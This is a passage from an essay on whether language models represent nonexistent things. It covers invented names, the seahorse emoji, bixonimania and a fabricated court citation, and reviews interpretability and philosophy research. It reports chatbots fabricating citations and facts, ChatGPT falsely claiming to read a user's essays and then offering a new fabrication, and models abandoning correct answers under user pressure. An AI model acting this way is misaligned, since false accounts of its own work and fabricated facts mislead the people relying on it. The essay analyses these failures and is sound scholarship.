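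"Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activate the known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the imaginary Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" activate the unknown-name feature.

The researchers then asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined to answer almost every time when the researchers turned up the unknown-name feature. Turning up the known-name feature made it decline only slightly less often than usual. For example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but the model made up an answer when the known-name feature was turned up. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

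These changes were about twice as large as the activations, so they are better evidence of what the features can do than of what they normally do. In an experiment more informative about normal behavior, the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the model could add anything in the unknown-name direction. The model then declined far less often, which suggests that it normally depends on that direction when it declines.

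Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism in the model's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Some heads carry facts from a name to the end of the question, where the answer begins, and these heads attended less to unknown names. Turning up the unknown-name feature made them attend less to known names too, so the feature seems to interfere with recalling facts as well as encouraging the model to decline.

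The dictionary of features came from Gemma 2 before it was trained as a chatbot, so the model had learned to separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones just by predicting text. The later training seems to have built on this ability.

### A model that declines by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a partial copy of the model from features people can interpret, traced which features affected which, and tested the results on the model itself.

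When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no definite record of him. Features connected with sport pushed it towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The researchers found that the chat format itself activates this group, so the model declines by default. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the group, and Haiku answered "Basketball". When they turned up the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, such as chess.

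Haiku behaves differently outside a chat. It continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Naming a sport is a sensible way to predict text here, since one probably comes next.

Two questions about real people show how the mechanism can go wrong. Joshua Batson is one of the paper's authors, but when the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, Haiku answered that it could not confidently name one. The features involved were much the same as for Batkin. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Features for known names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Recognising the name seems to have been enough to prevent Haiku from declining, although it could not recall the fact it needed.

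Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they had to make very large changes to get interesting effects. From their account, we would expect turning up the features for unknown names to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, but it did not. However, the experiments with Batkin and Karpathy changed Haiku's answers in the predicted ways, so the account is probably right, though incomplete.

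### Do other models start by declining?

In other models, the inclination to answer seems to come first. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models with between 3 and 14 billion weights. Just before a model writes anything, it has a score for every possible next token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know":

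Δ = best score for answering − best score for abstaining

If Δ is positive, the model is inclined to answer. This matched what the models did about 98% of the time. Because each part of a network adds something to the final activation, the researchers could also work out how much each part contributed to Δ.

Typically, about 5% of a model's parts largely determined whether it answered or abstained. The parts that pushed it toward answering tended to be in earlier layers. Those that pushed it toward abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the result. On average, the models were inclined to answer 27% of the questions that had no answer.

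Strengthening the parts that favour abstaining was not a good remedy, because the models then also declined more questions they could have answered. A small program that read each part's contribution separately decided correctly about 12 percentage points more often than the models' own scores did, and wrongly abstained less than half as often. So when the models added up these contributions, they lost some information about which questions had no answer.

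This doesn't contradict the account of Haiku, because companies train their models differently. Nguyen and colleagues also used different questions. Some were about passages that lacked the answer, and none specifically tested invented names.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gives a reason to be careful about experiments that increase or decrease refusals by changing a model's activations. Kazei found several directions in the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, that made its responses begin like refusals. Only about a third of these responses were refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same word, without changing its activations, worked equally well. Pushing the activations the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers unchanged.

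Kazei concludes that such a direction controls how the model's answer begins, not the model's knowledge. In Gemma 2 2B, the model in which Ferrando and colleagues found their strongest effects, a large push produced complete refusals 87% of the time, and smaller pushes only 30 to 40%. Refusals produced this way are therefore weak evidence of a change in what the model recognises. Ferrando and colleagues have better evidence of such a change, because their features also altered the model's attention to a name. Kazei also looked for a feature that was active when Qwen made things up, and found none. The ordinary process of answering may simply produce fabrications when a fact is missing.

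### Obscure names and invented names

The names that Ferrando and colleagues counted as unknown mostly came from Wikidata, so they belonged to real players, films, cities and songs. The unknown-name features were also more active for 283 real songs released too late to appear in the models' training data. This suggests that the features do not track whether the named thing exists. To test this, researchers have to compare invented names with obscure real ones.

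Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, made this comparison in four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish models. Brzezinka collected 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones for each of four types (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), and asked a one-sentence question about each name. The main measure was how concentrated the activity in a layer was. If the *i*th unit has activation *a*ᵢ, its share of the activity is *p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ² / Σ*a*ⱼ², and the concentration is Σ*p*ᵢ². This is 1 if only one unit is active, and 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 if four units are equally active and the rest are silent. Brzezinka also measured the entropy of these shares, and expected activity to be more concentrated for names the model could recall something about.

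The table shows how well the better of the two measures separated the groups of athletes. A score of 1 means it separated them perfectly, and 0.5 means it did no better than chance.

| Model | Famous and invented | Famous and obscure | Obscure and invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

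Famous athletes were about as easy to separate from real but obscure ones as from invented ones. Obscure and invented athletes were much harder to tell apart, and Brzezinka writes that the measure "reads familiarity, not existence". The models did separate these two groups to some extent, but this need not mean that they had any information about who exists. Brzezinka points out that invented names may be slightly odd as strings of letters, or that a model may have come across some of the obscure athletes.

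The signal had almost no effect on what the Bielik models wrote. In 2,520 answers about athletes, they declined twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged them from doing so more often, but Google's Gemma-4-12B often declined despite it. Gemma declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. If Gemma had been responding to whether the athletes existed, it should have declined much more often for the invented ones than for the obscure ones.

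Familiarity doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. By a strict standard, the smallest Bielik model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly every time, and the largest did so for only 19. Smaller models often identified the person correctly but then invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. These mistakes resemble Haiku's answer about Karpathy.

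In a larger study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) used 240 invented names and 1,200 real Polish names, sorted by how often people looked them up on Wikipedia. Models trained mainly or additionally on Polish text gave higher familiarity scores to more popular names. Brzezinka compared two of these models with their earlier versions and found that the correlation between familiarity and popularity had risen after the additional training, from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. We would expect this if the signal reflects how much a model has read about something.

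Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are a harder case because their scores separated real names from invented ones but hardly depended on popularity. This may not be a signal of existence. Brzezinka trained the probes on popular real names and invented ones, so they could have used any trace of how somebody made up the invented names. The names were of similar length, but invented names can be unusual in other ways. Without such traces, it is hard to see how a model could separate an obscure athlete's name from an invented one if it was trained on almost no text about that athlete.

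When Brzezinka turned down a familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B, the model went from declining to answer for 24% of well-known names to declining for all of them. Turning the direction up reduced the share of unknown names for which it declined from 73% to zero. This confirms the earlier results in a newer and larger model, though Kazei's warning about refusals still applies.

These experiments did not include famous names for things that don't exist. If a direction tracked existence, "Vulcan" should fall on the same side as "Wilson Brown". If it tracked familiarity, "Vulcan" should fall on the same side as "Neptune", which seems much more likely. By the standard that Ferrando and colleagues used, "Sherlock Holmes" would count as a known name for any model that could give his address and his friend's profession. A familiarity signal may help a model abstain about entermolecule chemistry,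 but there is little reason to expect it to help with bixonimania once enough people have written about it.

### The seahorse emoji

There is no seahorse emoji. A formal proposal for one was rejected in 2018. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes an analysis by Theia Vogel, who found in 2025 that GPT-5, Claude and other models confidently answered that the emoji existed. When people asked to see it, ChatGPT often produced a different emoji, identified it as wrong, and tried again several times.

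Many people also believe that there is a seahorse emoji, so models may have learned the mistake from them. Vogel suggests that people and models may instead have both inferred that one exists because many other sea creatures have emojis. Either would explain why models answer "yes", but not why they then produce the wrong symbol.

*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation from Brian Huang. To write "hello", a model has to build a final activation similar to the list of numbers for the token "hello". It compares the activation with the list for every token by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results, and the tokens that match best get the highest scores. To write a seahorse emoji, it builds an activation that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". The same method would work for a fish, because a fish emoji exists. No token matches the combination for a seahorse, so the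 highest score goes to something close, such as a fish or horse emoji. That emoji then becomes part of the model's input. Because it doesn't fit text that introduced a seahorse emoji, an apology and another attempt become likely.

Vogel supported this account with the logit lens, a method that treats a middle layer's activation as if it came from the final layer and checks which tokens it would produce. This is reasonable evidence that a model builds the combination before it writes anything. The evidence would be stronger if someone removed the "seahorse" part from the activation and showed that the wrong emoji changed as expected. Outsiders also can't inspect the activations of GPT-5 or Claude, so applying the explanation to them assumes they work like models with public weights.

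On Huang's account, the model represents what the user asked for quite well, but outputs the wrong symbol at the last step because no matching symbol exists. This explains the error without assuming that the model wants to please anybody. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* instead presents ChatGPT's behaviour as an example of bending the truth to satisfy the user.

Unlike Wilson Brown, seahorses and emojis are both very familiar, so a signal of unfamiliarity would probably not have helped. The seahorse emoji is like "golden mountain" in this respect. These reports all describe models from 2025. Later models may well answer correctly because they have had many articles about the mistake to learn from.

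### What is so and what someone believes

A model that reads a story has to separate what is true in the story from what a character believes. Earlier studies found that models' activations contain separate traces of different characters' beliefs. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, asked whether models separate beliefs from reality in the same way that they separate paintings, dreams and the past from it.

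They gave models short texts in which, for example, a cup was blue in reality but green in a painting, a film, a dream, someone's belief, or the past. Each text ended by mentioning the cup again. In their main model, a small version of Qwen, they could read both colours from the activations at the last word. They then looked for a small set of directions that determined which colour the model would report. To test a set, they ran the model on two texts and replaced only the part of one activation along those directions with the matching part of the other. If the directions were right, the model would report the painted colour instead of the real one.

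Steele and colleagues could control the answer with at most four directions. Directions they found with one kind of text also worked on others, in three unrelated families of models. They conclude that a model stores the colour separately from a tag that marks where the colour applies, and that it uses the same kind of tag for beliefs, pictures and times. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier had already proposed that people understand all these contexts by one operation.

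This helps to explain how a model can report Stahl's claim that phlogiston escapes from burning wood without asserting it. But the tag depends on how the text labels a claim, not on whether the claim is true. The model tags the cup as blue in reality only because the text calls it blue after the words "In reality", and a description of Vulcan after those words would presumably get the same tag. Models use the same mechanism for the past as for dreams, although past events really happened. So the experiment shows that models can keep track of which claims belong to which context, but not that they can identify which context is the actual world.

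### Can a model report what is in its activations?

A model might contain a signal that a name is unfamiliar and still be unable to report it. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure that it knew a certain player or film, and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". It favoured "Yes" even for unknown names. When they amplified the model's internal feature for unknown names, "Yes" became less likely for known names, so the feature has some influence on what the model reports about itself. Without that intervention, the model's answers were a less accurate guide to what it knew than its activations were.

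Jack Lindsey, who led the study of Haiku, designed a more direct test. Researchers add the direction for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* reports evidence from October 2025 that language models "can introspect on their internal states".

Such a test can easily produce misleading successes. Adding the direction for bread may make a model more likely to write "bread" in response to any question, and disturbing its activations may make it more likely to answer "yes" to anything. A strict version of the test therefore counts an answer only if the model both reports that something is unusual and identifies the concept. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* applies this standard to a very large model with public weights and does not reproduce Lindsey's result.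 Size and chatbot training therefore don't guarantee the ability, though some of Anthropic's models may still have it.

The same article reports that Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment on other large open models in 2026 and found that the models could detect that something was wrong but could not identify the concept. That ability might be enough for a model to warn a user about an invented name, but it would not be enough for the model to report reliably what it was representing.

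## Is a model that describes something non-existent representing anything?

A model may answer a question about an invented name even if its activations mark the name as unfamiliar. Its answer might be a false claim about real things, a claim about something with no instances, or words without content. Which it is depends on the example, as four outputs illustrate.

The first is a citation of *Matter of Bourguignon*, a court case that a chatbot made up and a lawyer named Lee cited in a brief. The second is an explanation of "entermolecule chemistry", one of the terms Jung and Gonen invented. The third is Copilot's description of bixonimania as a rare condition, and the fourth is the claim that there is a seahorse emoji.

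### Four outputs compared

The claim that there is a seahorse emoji is the simplest case. Seahorses and emojis both exist, and an official list settles which emojis there are. The claim would be true if one of those emojis depicted a seahorse. None does, so the claim is a false representation of real things, much like the thought that King's College is on fire.

There are no cases of bixonimania, but the preprints describe a sign and a cause for it. Copilot's statement about it therefore has content, as Stahl's claims about phlogiston did.

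The invented citation contains two claims, that a court decided a certain case and that the law is as the case supposedly held. The second claim is about real things and could be true, since another court may have laid down the same rule. The first is harder to classify. If *Matter of Bourguignon* is a name like "Vulcan", no fact determines which of several possible decisions would have been that case. But a legal citation normally includes a court, a year and a page in a series of reports, so we can treat it as a description, as Russell would. The first claim then means that exactly one decision fits these details, which is false.

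The explanation of "entermolecule chemistry" is the oddest of the four. Suppose a model, drawing on "enteric" and "macromolecule", replies that it is the study of how large molecules react in the gut. Somebody probably does study this, so the description may fit a real science, but the model wrongly suggests that chemists use this term for it. Suppose instead that the model says only that entermolecule chemistry began in Leiden in 1987. Leiden is a real town, but it is hard to say what would have to have begun there for the claim to be true. This reply comes closest to words without content, although most of its individual words are meaningful.

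### What four theories imply

Philosophers developed their accounts of chatbots' words mainly for names of real things, such as "Paris", and have written less about names that refer to nothing. The first row of the table gives general claims that defenders of each theory make. The other verdicts are inferences from those claims, except the one with an asterisk, which comes from an essay about invented citations.

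| | Inherited reference | Derived content | Interpretationism | Internalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General claim | A model's names can refer to what people used them for | False but intelligible text has content; new names are a problem | An unsupported claim can express a belief if it predicts other answers | Words can have content without referring |
| Invented case | Purports to refer, but to nothing* | The details have content; the name may not | A belief if other answers about the case agree with it | Content from links with courts, parties and rulings |
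| "Entermolecule chemistry" | No earlier use to inherit | The definition has content; the term has at most what the definition gives it | No belief unless the answers agree | Content from links with the parts of the word |
| Bixonimania | Inherits a use that leads back to a hoax | Content from the preprints | A belief if it affects medical advice | Content from links with eyelids, screens and light |
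| Seahorse emoji | "Seahorse" and "emoji" apply to real things; the claim is false | Has content and is false | A belief, which would explain repeated attempts to write the emoji | Content from "seahorse" and "emoji" |

The theories hardly disagree about the emoji. A false sentence can still have derived content. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a model that gives the wrong year for Shakespeare's birth has still produced an intelligible sentence.

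The theories differ more about expressions that nobody has used before. An account based on inheritance applies only to the parts of "entermolecule", whereas an internalist can look for any connections the model has made. Interpretationism is a theory of beliefs rather than words, so it could imply that a model has no beliefs about entermolecule chemistry even if the model's sentences on the subject have content.

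### A citation with no case behind it

anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, considers the objection that an invented citation can't even fail to refer, because there was never anything for it to refer to. The essay's answer is that the citation purports to refer. It has the form that lawyers use to find and assess legal authorities, so people can act on it before anyone discovers that the case doesn't exist. anotherpanacea prefers Russell's treatment of such expressions to Meinong's, and so does not suppose that there is a non-existent case for the citation to be about.

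An expression does not have content merely because people act on it. If Recanati is right about Lacan, people have built careers on words that have no content. The citation has a better claim to having content because it specifies what would count as finding the case. anotherpanacea's conclusion therefore seems right, but the citation's details support that conclusion better than its effects do.

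anotherpanacea then asks what a chatbot lacks if its sentences can refer, and borrows an idea from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. Sellars thought that a language must do more than connect sentences with one another. Its words, as things in the world themselves, must also follow patterns that other things in the world impose on them, which he called "picturing". A model without tools has learned from people whose words the world had corrected, but nothing corrects its new sentences before it produces them. A model with access to a database of cases is in a better position, because a search can show that a case is missing.

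This explains the fabricated citation well, because lawyers keep nearly complete records of cases. It works less well for bixonimania, which Copilot probably found by searching the web. A search engine gives a model only what people have written about eyelids, so searching can't correct a claim that nobody has yet disputed.

### Does a model represent propositions?

So far the question has been whether the words have content. Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that there is nothing suitable inside a model for them to express, and that this is why models fabricate:

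1. To produce only true statements, a model would have to represent the difference between truth and falsehood.
2. Propositions are what is true or false, and single words are not.
3. Current models represent words and parts of words, but have no units that stand for propositions.
4. So truth and falsehood cannot constrain what models write in the way that factual statements require.

Mácha requires three things of such a unit. It must have a truth value or a probability. Engineers must be able to find and change it independently of other units. Something in the model's training or design must tie it to a state of affairs that can be checked.

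The best evidence that models lack such units comes from attempts to edit the models. In one experiment that Mácha cites, researchers corrected a model that gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia". It then gave the right answer, Windhoek, but became less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. Mácha concludes that models have no proper place to store a fact, and proposes that engineers try giving each basic proposition its own direction.

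The Namibia experiment shows that models store facts in ways that overlap. But Mácha accepts that models represent basic propositions, spread over a vast number of vectors. The overlap would prevent truth from guiding a model only if such guidance required separate representations, which is doubtful, because brains probably don't keep each belief in a separate place either. Steele and colleagues also changed which colour a model reported for a cup by altering a few directions, so some of what a model represents can be recombined.

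Another weakness of the argument is that it applies equally to true answers. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had no unit for a proposition when it credited Andrej Karpathy with somebody else's paper, it presumably had none when it said that Michael Jordan played basketball. The lack of propositions can't by itself explain why one answer was wrong and the other right. Mácha could reply that the true answer was the more probable text, but then that difference in probability is the explanation.

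Mácha usefully distinguishes this problem from the fact that nobody gives models a reliable source of truths. Copilot's mistake about bixonimania came from its source, and even a model with a perfect unit for every proposition might have accepted the preprint. The Bourguignon citation did not come from a faulty source, so it is a much better example of what Mácha wants to explain.

Mácha also challenges interpretationism. Davidson held that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if most of what they believe is true by our own standards. Mácha argues that models make too much up to meet this condition. David Chalmers answered a similar objection by pointing out that people also give many wrong answers. Mácha replies that people make mistakes against a background of beliefs they can justify, whereas a model produces everything by the same statistical process.

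The strength of this objection depends on which questions we count. Models fabricate most when people ask about obscure or invented things, which is why researchers ask about them. They do much better on ordinary requests. Stone and Stojnić quote the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 in 2025 to find a camp for his children on two odd days. It produced almost a dozen options, all real. Mácha would have a strong case against interpretationism if most of a model's answers were like the Bourguignon citation, but most are not.

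### Repetition, inference and correction

Interpretationists need evidence of how a model's answers fit together. The simplest test is to ask the same question in many new conversations and check whether the details agree. Some variation in wording is normal because models pick tokens partly at random. But if a model puts *Matter of Bourguignon* in a different court and a different year each time, there is no particular case that it takes to exist. Each answer still has content, as each of a liar's inconsistent stories does.

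Agreement among a model's answers is weaker evidence than disagreement. A model might explain "entermolecule chemistry" the same way every time because the parts of the word always suggest the same thing. It would then have a stable tendency to construct that answer, which is not the same as having had a view before anyone asked.

A second test is whether the claim affects the model's answers about other things. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that if a model's answers place Lu at Harvard, they should also place Lu's office in Cambridge. But a model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, so it can stay consistent within a conversation just by building on them. It is therefore better to ask about the consequences in a new conversation. For example, a researcher could ask for a list of sea creatures that have emojis, without mentioning seahorses, and check whether it includes the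 seahorse.

The bixonimania case does well on this test. When chatbots suggested the disease to users who had not named it, they were combining the description in the preprints with the users' symptoms, as a doctor would use a belief about a disease. This is good evidence that the description had content for the chatbots, whether they got it from training or from a search.

The third test is whether a model gives up the claim when someone corrects it. A belief should respond to evidence, but Stone and Stojnić describe research in which chatbots frequently abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. So giving up a claim shows little about belief unless the model also resists bad corrections.

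When Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading her essays, it replied that it was reading "every word". After she pointed out that the lines it quoted were not hers, it apologised and said that it could usually read articles on one website but had failed to open an essay on another. It had not read the articles on the first website either, so it had replaced one fabrication with another that suited the new state of the conversation. The hypothesis that ChatGPT was producing a plausible continuation of the conversation fits this much better than the hypothesis that it had believed the quotations were real and then learned that they were not.

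ChatGPT behaved differently with the seahorse emoji. It rejected each wrong symbol but kept claiming that a right one existed. We would expect the same of someone who believed the emoji existed and kept pressing the wrong key, but the mechanism Brian Huang proposed would also explain this behavior.

### Four conditions for a belief

Behaviour may not settle the matter, but researchers can also read and alter a model's activations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose looking for beliefs inside the model. They point out that the usual ways of measuring a person's confidence, such as offering bets, don't work on a system that can't receive money. Instead, they ask whether a model internally tags claims as true or false, and whether those tags affect what it writes. They set four conditions, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.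 The seahorse emoji is a convenient test case for these conditions because similar claims are easy to check against the official emoji list.

The first condition is accuracy, which means the tags should mostly be right about things we would expect the model to know. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer this to requiring reasonable beliefs, which are harder to test for. A representation can meet this condition and still contain errors. Researchers could train a probe on claims about emojis for fish, octopuses and many other animals, including some that have no emoji. If the probe was right about nearly all of these but marked the seahorse claim as true, that would suggest a false belief rather than a faulty probe.

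An accurate probe might still be detecting something that merely tends to accompany truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give the examples of being true and easy to verify online, and being true and believed by most Westerners. A probe might also detect what people commonly believe. Many people wrongly believe that there is a seahorse emoji, so a probe that marked the claim that the emoji exists as true might have found either the model's own mistake or its correct representation of other people's mistake.

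The second condition is coherence. A model that tags "There is a seahorse emoji" as true should also tag "One of the emojis is a seahorse" as true and "There is no seahorse emoji" as false. It should also handle combinations, such as "There is a seahorse emoji and a fish emoji". Earlier probes failed simple tests of this kind. One probe's accuracy fell from over 80% on common facts to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not". But coherence doesn't rule out the worry about common beliefs, because what most people believe about emojis is probably coherent too.

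Uniformity, the third condition, requires the same tag to work for different subjects. If the direction that separates true from false claims about emojis also does so for cities and numbers, it is less likely to be tracking a peculiarity of emojis. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity. In one study, the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They admit that this condition is partly practical, since a representation that differed for each subject would be little use to anyone trying to read it.

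The last condition is use. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. For the emoji, researchers could push the tag towards falsehood and see whether the model stops trying to write the symbol. This test is the best way to distinguish a model's own mistake from its record of other people's. A model that only represented what people believe should go on reporting that many people believe in the emoji, but not try to produce one.

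Theia Vogel's results with the logit lens suggest that a model combines "seahorse" with "emoji" before it writes anything. A model would presumably need the same combination to deny that there is a seahorse emoji, so the results are evidence that the model represents what "seahorse emoji" means, but not that it believes the emoji exists.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no representation that meets all four conditions. They think crediting models with beliefs would not be very helpful in that case. The sentence "There is a seahorse emoji" would still be false, because its content does not depend on whether the model believes it.

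### Making sense of nonsense words

Unlike "seahorse emoji", which is made of familiar words, "entermolecule" is not a word. Experiments with nonsense words help to explain how a model can produce a sensible-looking account of such a term. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary passages with random nonsense. They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "in", and endings such as "-ing", then asked models to translate the result into English.

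In a passage about American law, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly translated "sprarb phlaint" as "federal law" and recovered the main point, that federal law prevails over state law. But it wrote about cigarette warnings, while the original was about medical device labels. A later version of Gemini did almost as well when every content word in the passage was replaced with "BLANK".

Some of the texts were too new to have been in the training data. One was a Reddit post asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned the nonsense version into a post asking whether MSG, a flavouring, was safe to eat in the United States. The post had the shopper, the grocery store shelf, the taste at home and the confusing search for advice, but the food and the country were wrong. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", the model wrote about a Dutch smoked beef instead.

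Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, tested GPT-5.1 on 150 passages. Its translations averaged 0.59 in similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.43 for a random passage of the same genre. Only models that reason before answering could do the task well. Famous books scored highest, with 0.99 for *Great Expectations*, so memory helped. But one unpublished student essay scored 0.92, and in nine pairs of passages on matching topics, those from the training data scored only slightly higher than the student essays, 0.69 against 0.61, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

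These results count against the idea that models only repeat what they have read. They also show that the structure of a passage reveals far more about its content than most people would guess. But they do not show that the nonsense words had a meaning of their own. Each passage began as ordinary English, and the researchers normally used the same nonsense word for the same English word throughout. The passages are more like Pepys's shorthand than like "blahbedy red", because the model had to recover content that somebody had already given them, and its answer can be checked against the original.

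If a passage of nonsense had no original, a model could probably translate it just as fluently, but nothing would make the translation right or wrong. A model that explains "entermolecule chemistry" is in roughly this position. It infers a likely meaning from the parts of the unfamiliar word and the form of the question. The same ability produces a recovery or an error when there is an original to compare with, and a fabrication when there is none. The MSG post already shows how this happens, since the model added specific details that nobody had written. Lupyan and Yang encouraged such details by instructing models not to fall back on words like "something" when they could not identify a word.

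Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness* objects that the person who writes the prompt supplies the structure, and that the model merely transforms it without thinking. The experiments do not show that models think. But the prompt did not contain "federal law", and the model could produce the phrase only because it had learned how people write about such things. So the model contributes much of the content, even if all of it derives from what people have written.

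Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also had a model play *The Gostak*, a text adventure game whose vocabulary is almost entirely invented. When a command fails, the game replies "That's not a dape I recognise." After ten minutes of play, the model defined "dape" as a valid command, which is roughly right. Playing the game is much closer to learning a word than translating a passage is, because the game responds to mistakes. A model that gives a mistaken account of entermolecule chemistry gets no such response.

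*The Gostak* had an author who decided how its words worked. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks with no such author. Models write stories in a version of English where new words replace, say, all the nouns. The paper presents the results as evidence that models work with meanings and not only with likely sequences of words. A new noun in these stories can get its meaning only from how the model uses it, so a reader would need to check whether the model uses it consistently from one sentence to the next.

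### Playing a part

Perhaps it is a mistake to ask whether a chatbot believes in bixonimania, because it is only playing a part. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of chatbots as playing characters. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. If the user gives up and regenerates the answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier answers. It said what a player who had chosen an object would say, without having chosen one.

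On this view, the chatbot that cited *Matter of Bourguignon* was playing a well-informed legal assistant, and it produced a case because such an assistant would have one to cite. It was not asserting that the case existed, just as an actor playing a doctor who diagnoses a fever is not asserting that anybody in the theatre has one. The view also explains why ChatGPT gave way to Guinzburg, since an obliging assistant apologises when a client is annoyed.

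The chatbot's sentences can still have content. An actor can say "The capital of France is Lyon" without asserting it, and the sentence is still false. Stone and Stojnić insist on this distinction between content and assertion, and compare a chatbot with a chess program. The program's moves are real chess moves even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules. Similarly, what the chatbot wrote about the seahorse emoji can be a false English sentence even though nobody asserted it.

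Pretence might matter more for the name of the invented case, since Kripke's account of "Sherlock Holmes" relies on it. But Conan Doyle intended to write fiction, and if chatbots have no intentions, they can't literally pretend. If they do have intentions, they might sometimes intend to inform people. So the comparison with acting is better for predicting what a chatbot will write than for describing its state of mind.

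Mácha compares chatbots with Frankfurt's bullshitter, who understands what truth is but chooses to ignore it. Mácha thinks a model's indifference to truth results instead from how engineers built it, so the comparison doesn't imply that a chatbot is deliberately pretending. But if models represent the difference between true and false to some extent, as Herrmann and Levinstein think possible, Mácha's account exaggerates their indifference.

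Even if the chatbot asserted nothing, Lee asserted that *Matter of Bourguignon* existed when she cited it to a court. As anotherpanacea points out, she was answerable for that claim because a lawyer is supposed to find and read an opinion before relying on it. There was no opinion to read, so the citation's content can't have come from her own knowledge of the case. It came from the chatbot's words, and it was definite enough that anyone with access to the court's records could discover that the claim was false.
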